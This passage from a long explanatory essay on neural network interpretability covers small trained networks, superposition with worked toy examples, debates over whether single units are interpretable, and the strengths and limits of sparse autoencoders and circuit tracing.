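and its scores for the two positions are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. For the list 3, 5 the hidden units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

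The trained network is slightly less tidy and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. The researchers derived this error rate from the weights by dividing the possible inputs into six regions, within each of which the network is linear. They also explained a network with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, though they are less sure that they fully understand it. Checking each region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

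The next network they studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and it gets 95.3% of ten-number lists right. The researchers could interpret some of its units. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum (both treat a negative maximum as zero). After the network reads 3 and 5, these units hold about 3 and 2. Three more units fit into the same small circuit, but most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the researchers could not explain all of them. They used what they had learned to build a network by hand that reaches 99%, but it has 22 hidden units rather than 16, and they could not match most of the trained network's units to units in their own. Outside researchers have since described more of the units, but mainly by fitting formulas to recorded activations.

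This does not clearly refute Søgaard, because the Alignment Research Center sets an unusually strict standard for explanation. An explanation must make it possible to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, and the estimate should be at least as good as one from running the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, the explanation must also leave no more to coincidence than training introduced. The researchers measure this in bits, and their account of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits, which they think plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did.

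An explanation of this kind also doesn't have to make sense to people. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a network that outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold. If each holds about once in a million inputs, all three hold together about once in 10¹⁸, which is too rare to estimate by running random inputs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples, without knowing what any of the conditions means. Søgaard asks only whether an expert can say why the outputs follow from the inputs. An expert might be able to do that for the 432-parameter network without being able to derive its accuracy.

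Still, experts who put substantial effort into this network could not say what most of its units do, so it seems opaque by Søgaard's definition too. Søgaard could reply that 432 parameters is not small. He gives no limit, but he describes older spam filters and credit-risk models as having hundreds or thousands of parameters, and contrasts them with modern networks that have millions or billions. If "small" instead means few enough to hold in short-term memory, the hypothesis is little more than the claim that people can understand what they can keep in mind.

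Size cannot explain why a person can read the spam filter word by word but not the unexplained network, since the filter has 431 parameters and the network has 432. The filter's parameters are named and act separately, unlike the network's hidden units, which are unnamed and affect one another at every step.

### What becomes simpler with size

Some properties of a system become easier to predict as it grows. If a box contains 100 gas molecules, the number in its left half typically differs from 50 by about 5, or 10%. With 10²² molecules, the typical difference is about one part in a hundred billion. Simon and colleagues use gases as a model for deep learning theory. Physicists derive the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, by supposing an infinite number of particles, and it accurately describes finite amounts of gas. A theory that followed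 every parameter of a large network seems hopeless to them, but a theory of the whole population of units may be feasible. They expect such a theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), from the group behind AlgZoo, studied plain layered networks with random weights. They used the weights to estimate each output's average over random inputs, without running the network. Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and estimates the distribution of the activations in each successive layer. Width helps because each unit in a wide layer adds up many weakly related numbers, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm keeps track of the largest departures from that curve.

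One of the networks that Wu and colleagues tested has four hidden layers of 256 units and 327,680 weights, more than 750 times as many as the unexplained AlgZoo network. The best versions of the algorithm were more accurate than random sampling given the same amount of computation, across budgets that differed by a factor of ten million. In some cases, sampling needed over 100 times as much computation to match them. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the level of detail that the algorithm tracks. With K = 2, doubling the width would cut this limit to a quarter, and doubling the depth would quadruple it.

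The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method would need a way to find out which ones to track. Even for random networks, the method breaks down as they get deeper, according to AIcrowd, a contest platform that is co-organising a competition to improve on it. AIcrowd calls the case of trained networks "remarkably hard".

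An average over all inputs also doesn't explain why a network labeled one photograph "heron", just as the temperature of a gas can't be used to locate a particular molecule. Size may therefore help with the missing measures while making individual predictions harder to explain. Some evidence suggests that it helps with features too. Simon and colleagues report that separately trained networks tend to represent their inputs more similarly as they become larger and more accurate, so work on interpreting one network might carry over to another. The strength of this tendency depends on how researchers measure similarity.

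### Short summaries and faithful ones

If a network is too large to grasp, people need a shorter account of it, and shortening usually costs accuracy. Søgaard compares this to summarising a document, where the more a summary condenses, the more likely it is to include something that the original does not support. For a network, the best summary is the one with the lowest total cost:

cost = disagreement with the network + λ × length of the summary

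The number λ expresses how much accuracy a reader is willing to give up for brevity. As a small example, suppose that the input x to the function g from the earlier table is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, disagreement is the share of inputs for which the summary is wrong, and length is the number of cases.

| Summary of g | Cases | Inputs it gets right | Cost if λ = 0.1 | Cost if λ = 0.2 |
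|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12x + 19 everywhere | 1 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4x + 3 up to 30, 12x + 19 above | 2 | 85% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| All three cases | 3 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The complete description suits a reader who minds length only a little, and the single formula suits one who minds it twice as much. The choice also depends on the inputs, because for someone who only uses values above 30, the single formula is both the shortest summary and perfectly faithful.

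Engineers can sometimes remove 95% of a real network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000, which Søgaard regards as far too many for transparency. A saliency map, which gives each part of the input a single score for its influence on the output, is short enough to take in, but Søgaard cites research that found existing maps unreliable.

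People disagree about how unfaithful an explanation can be to the network it explains. Zerilli observes that researchers in explainable AI often prefer explanations that people can follow to ones that are complete or even realistic, and argues that this is broadly the right approach. Wetzel and colleagues warn that a simple substitute model works differently inside from the original network and can be a very unreliable guide to it, though they think the substitute can still give scientists insight into the network. Simon and colleagues make a related point about theories by noting that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use.

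The trade-off also suggests that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of size. Suppose an engineer adds a million hidden units to the XOR network and sets all their outgoing weights to zero. The network is now enormous, but the original nine parameters still explain everything it does, once somebody notices the zeros. A better measure is the length of the shortest faithful description, which nobody knows for large trained networks. Nguyen raises the possibility that some of them have no succinct description. Søgaard is more hopeful, because engineers can often train a much smaller network to imitate a large one. But the imitation is still a network, and as the 432-parameter case shows, it may have to be very small before anyone can read it.

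## Why learned features are hard to read

Unlike the spam filter's parameters, a network's hidden units have no names, and training does not give them any. Two arrangements of the units that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if people can read only one of them.

In some layers, the choice of axes is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If an engineer multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix, and multiplies the weights that act on the embeddings by its inverse, the numbers in the embeddings change but the model's outputs do not. An earlier interpretation of, say, the third number in each embedding would then no longer hold. The axes are less arbitrary in a layer of ReLUs, because each ReLU acts on a single unit and most such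 changes would alter the outputs. Elhage and colleagues think this encourages features to line up with single units, but does not guarantee it.

### Features as directions

Suppose a layer with two units has to record whether a photograph shows fur and whether it shows wheels. It could use one unit for each, or it could respond to fur with the activations (1, 1) and to wheels with (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0) when a photograph shows both. (This layer has no ReLUs, so its activations can be negative.) Later layers can still recover both facts, because the average of the two activations is 1 if there is fur and 0 if there is none, and half their difference does the same for wheels. But the first unit is hard to interpret on its own, because it responds equally to fur and wheels.

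A layer of a neural network can have a distributed representation, in which each feature involves several units and each unit takes part in several features. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues write that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

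In the fur and wheels example, the difficulty disappears once we look along the right directions. The activations of a layer with n units are a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. Word embeddings provide some of the evidence for linear representations. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen".

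On this account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A feature need not match a concept, which is a category that people use. Each unit, which many researchers call a neuron, is one axis of that space, so a feature coincides with a unit only if the feature's direction runs along that unit's axis.

### More features than dimensions

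Someone who knew the two directions in the example could separate fur from wheels perfectly, because the directions are perpendicular. A space with n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when a network does this.

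The input x is a list of n features. Each is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it with the same weights:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of biases. Each entry of WᵀW measures the overlap between two directions. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, and the overlap of a direction of length 1 with itself is 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

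L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, a model with m dimensions keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, because the errors from overlap outweigh the benefit of an extra feature. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, which is how often the features are absent. Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

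The case of three features in two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Let the directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of them overlap by −½. With b = 0, the model rebuilds its input as follows.

| Features present, x | Before the ReLU, WᵀWx | Rebuilt features, x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
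| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the ReLU sets the two overlaps of −½ to zero. Two equally active features are recovered at half strength, but if one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one is lost. Three equally active features cancel, so the output is the same as when no feature is active.

Mistakes are rare when features are sparse. If each of the three features is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, no feature is active for 72.9% of inputs and exactly one is active for 24.3%. The triangle makes mistakes only on the remaining 2.8%. A model that kept two features and dropped the third would make mistakes on the 10% of inputs where the third was present.

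A simplified calculation shows how the best arrangement depends on how often the features are active. Suppose the three features are equally important, have strength 1 when active, and are each active a fraction p of the time. With b fixed at 0, dropping one feature gives an average squared error of p. Giving one feature its own axis and pointing the other two in opposite directions along the second axis gives 2p², because the opposed features cancel when both are active. The triangle gives 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

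| Share of the time each feature is active | Drop one feature | One axis and an opposed pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.864 |

The triangle is best when p is below a third, the opposed pair when p is between a third and a half, and dropping a feature when p is above a half. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches between arrangements in their toy models and compared them to phase changes in physics.

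In the triangle, the first unit's activation is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, so it responds to all three features. Turning the axes helped with fur and wheels, but it doesn't help here, because three directions cannot line up with two axes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. If so, a person would have to work out what the larger network contains before they could read the real one.

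### Whether real networks behave this way

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. By 2025, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence pointed to superposition. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work The Decoder covered in *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. They examined the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models handle tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a space of a few thousand dimensions. They found that the models represent all the tokens, with overlaps that shrink in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows.

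Features in real data also tend to occur together, whereas those in the basic toy model are independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings without such correlations. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations change how features are arranged. Their toy models placed correlated features at right angles where possible and side by side where there was too little room.

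In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questioned the original example, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat and car unit famous. He now thinks the unit detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision two weeks later made clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

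Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might conclude that it mixes unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before. Units in smaller versions of the network covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

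A unit in a language model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against comparing the 90% figure directly with the 1.7% of units that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL units. Since the model has not changed, the difference must come from better tools and different standards of judgement, and it is hard to say how much is due to each.

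In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says that Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations count. For example, a unit for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

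Other research supports studying units directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that units provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate superposed features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that units are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

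*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each unit and what the unit adds to the model's output. One unit in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible, which makes it look polysemantic. But in both cases it adds "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that units contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

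These results conflict less with the MIT study than they seem to, because the two concern different parts of a model. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The token directions that the MIT researchers measured belong to this stream, while Cammarata and the others studied units in the layers that write to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the units. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, superposition is still an obstacle to reading what passes between layers, but a poor explanation for the confusing behaviour of single units.

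### Hard cases for the definition

Defining features as directions leaves open which directions count as features. If a network has one direction for cats and another for cars, there is also a direction halfway between them, and the definition gives no reason to exclude it. Elhage and colleagues regard "cat plus car" as a mixture of two features rather than a feature itself. They tentatively define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own unit. Cammarata's results make this definition harder to apply, because a small network may have one unit for cars where a larger one has several units for different kinds of car. Whether "car" is one feature or many then depends on how large a network is considered.

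Some properties do not fit on a single line. If a network represented the hour of the day along one direction, with midnight at 0 and 11 p.m. at 23, those two neighbouring hours would lie at opposite ends. Placing hour t on a circle, with activations (cos 15t°, sin 15t°), keeps neighbours together. A person could describe this as one two-dimensional feature, or as two features (a cosine and a sine) that nobody would think to name. If each hour counted as a feature, there would be 24 features in two dimensions, which would meet the definition of superposition even though the features are all related. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

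A network could also use different distances along one direction to represent different things. Suppose a unit's activation h is 1 for a cat and 2 for a car. A higher activation does not mean "more cat", but two ReLUs can still pick out the cats, since max(0, h) − 2max(0, h − 1) is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. Elhage and colleagues think that networks mostly avoid such codes because reading them takes extra steps. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear codes as one way a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Another is to use perpendicular directions that do not line up with the units, as in the fur and wheels example.

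A direction can be a real feature of a network without matching any human concept. When two features a and b usually occurred together and the toy model could store only one, it stored the combination (a + b)/√2. People may have no word for such a combination. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) cites research in which image classifiers' answers were strongly supported by parts of pictures where people see nothing relevant. In such cases, researchers who find the direction must still describe what it responds to.

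### The argument that reading is impossible in principle

In Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba argues that nobody will ever explain a network by finding meanings in its hidden units. Saba reasons that an explanation needs semantics, and that semantics requires combining parts in a way that can be undone. Since networks combine their parts irreversibly, Saba concludes that they cannot have semantics and nobody can explain them.

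The argument draws on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who in 1988 criticised neural networks as models of the mind. In a symbolic system, a compound expression keeps its parts. Anyone who has the sentence "Mary likes jazz" can get the three words back, and can replace "Mary" with "the girl next door" without learning a new kind of sentence. In a neural network, a unit's activation is a weighted sum, and the inputs and weights cannot be recovered from the sum. Saba imagines a unit that usually responds to hubcaps and has an activation of 0.87. Even if the unit has only two inputs, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would produce that number.

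The example leaves out information that an expert with a copy of the network can look up, such as the weights, which are fixed after training. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the bias is zero, the inputs 1.5 and 0.4 give an activation of 0.87, and so do 0.9 and 1.4. The expert can't tell from the activation alone which pair produced it, but can also record the inputs and so doesn't need to infer them.

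An observer can sometimes also work backwards from the compressed numbers to the features. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that shows how to recover a compressed list if most of its entries are zero. In the triangle example, adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the two compressed numbers, so (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) compress to the same pair. But if the observer knows that at least one feature is absent and none is negative, only (1, 1, 0) fits. The observer can then recover both active features at full strength, although the toy model's own output halves them.

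The claim that meaning requires reversible combination is also doubtful. In the XOR network, h₁ is 1 for both 01 and 10, so nobody can tell from h₁ which input was on. But h₁ still has a clear meaning, the number of inputs that are on, which helps explain the network's answer.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's concern about structure is harder to dismiss. If a network represented "dog bites man" by adding together directions for "dog", "bites" and "man", it would represent "man bites dog" the same way. To distinguish them, it could use separate directions for a dog that bites and a dog that is bitten. A person could still read such a network, but it would be harder, because they would need to know how its features encode who did what to whom as well as what the features are.

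### Whether the parts of a network represent anything

Duede raises a more limited doubt, finding no good reason to believe that a trained network's units, layers or weights stand for individual aspects of its target, the part of the world it is about. Duede accepts that networks have representations in the functional sense neuroscientists often use, where a pattern of activity represents something if it plays a certain role in producing behaviour. The doubt concerns the sense philosophers of science usually use, where a model represents its target by corresponding to it. A trained network as a whole has a target in this sense too, because its inputs and outputs stand for real quantities.

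In a simple regression model, nearly every variable stands for a measured quantity. At the other extreme, physicists have simulated fluids with particles that hop around a grid. These simulations produce realistic overall flow, though real fluids contain nothing like the grid. Philosophers call this second kind of model highly idealised, and Duede places deep networks near it.

One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their position in the periodic table and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that their conclusion assumes what it is meant to show. Each layer transforms the one before it, but that doesn't mean it represents whatever the earlier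 layer represents, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting rather than the orchard.

Duede also considers whether the contents might be present but spread across the whole network. If every weight helps represent everything, only the entire network can represent any particular thing. That would explain why researchers struggle to find meanings in the parts, but Duede thinks it gives them no reason to expect meanings there. Changing a single weight would alter what every unit contributes, and retraining the network would change all the weights.

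Later experiments suggest that real networks are less distributed than this. Shone and Dunlap switched units off to see which facts a language model would get wrong. They usually had to change many units to disturb one fact, but those units generally represented related concepts. Retraining can also move a feature to different units without changing the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues cite studies that found units with the same properties in separately trained networks, but Liang and colleagues found that such networks usually differ in their representations, so the similarity is limited.

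All this evidence concerns representation in the functional sense. It can show that a unit adds "John" to a model's answers, which helps someone trying to understand the model. A chemist who hopes to learn about materials from a network's hidden layers also needs independent evidence that the patterns in those layers correspond to real mechanisms, and on that point Duede's argument still stands.

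## How far present methods can read a network

To interpret part of a network, a researcher has to pick out the part, describe what it responds to, and check that the network uses it as the description implies. Older methods mostly skip the last step.

### Heat maps, labelled units and probes

A heat map is a saliency map drawn in colour over a photograph. It shows which parts of the photograph influence the network's output, but not which features in those parts matter. If the map highlights a bird's head, the network may be responding to the beak, the colour of the feathers or both. Some maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular kinds of map looked much the same.

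Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled the units of image classifiers automatically. They used photographs in which people had outlined objects, materials and other concepts, and measured how well the region that activates a unit most strongly overlaps each outline. If the unit's region and the outline of a lamp share 50 pixels and together cover 200, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The method assumes the right concept is among those outlined. A unit that detects a V shape, as Cammarata now believes the famous cat and car unit does, would come out as a mediocre detector of cats or cars.

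A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. For example, one of the disconnected units added to the XOR network earlier might copy the first input. A probe on the hidden layer could then tell 01 from 10 perfectly, even though the copying unit has no effect on the output.

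### Sparse autoencoders

Network dissection and probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It assumes that each list of activations is a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger stock, as superposition implies, and tries to recover the stock. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
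x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

A larger λ favours fewer or weaker features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to an image model, expanding the 768 activations for each image patch into 8,192 candidate features. Its penalty uses the features' average strength instead of their total, which only rescales λ. The reconstructions explained 99.78% of the variance in activations on test images.

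The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. When only the second feature is active, the activations are (−½, √3/2). An autoencoder that has learned the triangle's three directions can rebuild this point with one feature of strength 1. An autoencoder whose features point left, right, up and down can rebuild it with "left" at strength ½ and "up" at 0.87, a total of 1.37. Both have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty favours the triangle.

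After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The method works on large models. In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. According to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images.

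The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder estimates it as z, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the estimate is 0.95. Many newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of their strength.

Those designs still allow a worse distortion. Suppose a network has two perpendicular features that always occur together, each with strength 1. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2, while representing them as a single feature along the diagonal incurs a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, and uses one of the autoencoder's features instead of two. The autoencoder then learns one feature where the network has two. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect called absorption, in which a specific feature takes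 over part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities can fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles.

### How much of the model survives

Researchers test whether a reconstruction keeps what the model needs by splicing it in. They replace the original activations with x̂, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common score:

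loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction doesn't raise the loss at all, and 0 means that it is no better than setting the activations to zero. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4. The score is (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 0.95. It is this high mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.4, which means that the model typically gives the right token about a third less probability than before (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

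*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of about 0.94 to 0.98 for autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. But these autoencoders used roughly 1,100 to 2,000 active features at a time to describe activations with only 768 dimensions, so their descriptions were not short.

A stricter measure is the size of model that would perform equally well. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted a 16-million-feature autoencoder into OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

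The drop in performance also depends on which activations are replaced with reconstructions. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of ordinary units, called MLPs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that reconstructions of MLP activations tend to preserve performance better than those of attention outputs.

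The share of variance explained can mislead too, because a few enormous activations may account for most of the variance. If one direction accounts for 90% of it, an autoencoder that captures that direction and half of the remaining variance explains 95%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers ten language models, therefore separately measures the error outside the dominant direction, which would be 50% in this example.

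A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random features did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure of interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features predict known concepts. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is the network's own, since people and language models can also find sensible labels for partly random features.

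### Whether the same features come back

If an autoencoder finds the features a network has, a second one trained from a different random start should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, and only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that ten times more data raised the loss recovered in one setting only from 0.972 to 0.977, and the paper's subtitle includes the warning that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

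The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary, the set of features it can learn. A larger dictionary may divide one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and individual features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

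Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them predict, intervene and understand causes for the purpose at hand.

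This seems a good answer to splitting, since one researcher may need a feature for birds and another a feature for herons. It works less well for random starts, because two autoencoders with identical settings serve the same purpose, so a difference in purpose can't explain why they disagree. Either may still be useful, but a feature that appears in only one needs further evidence before anyone treats it as a fact about the network.

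Comparisons with simple probes have also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with probes on raw activations across 113 datasets. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage, even in hard conditions such as very little data or wrong labels, where a good set of features should help most. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority after finding that simple probes on raw activations were better at detecting harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data.

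These comparisons suit probes, because the researchers already know which concept they want to find and have labelled examples of it. The argument for autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label.

### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to follow how features combine to produce an answer, one prompt at a time. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the MLPs from their input. At layer ℓ it computes

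a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP. JumpReLU returns its input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Each feature can contribute to every later layer, so one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates. The loss is again a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, summed over the layers. The penalty for a feature with activation a and output directions of total length d is λ tanh(c × d × a), where c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature is penalized little more than a moderately strong one.

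The researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder to build a replacement model made of features. Their largest replacement model for a small 18-layer language model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token. It picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those the original got right with at least 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

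A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is not reliable enough to explain one particular answer, so researchers build a local replacement model for the chosen prompt. It copies the original's attention patterns and adds an error term at each layer to correct what the transcoder got wrong. Its output matches the original's exactly only because of these error terms, which remain unexplained.

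With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a constant weight. If a feature has activation 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the next feature. If other features contribute 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 0.9, and the next feature is active if its threshold is below 0.9. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose arrows run from the words of the prompt through features to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the most influential arrows, and the researchers label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

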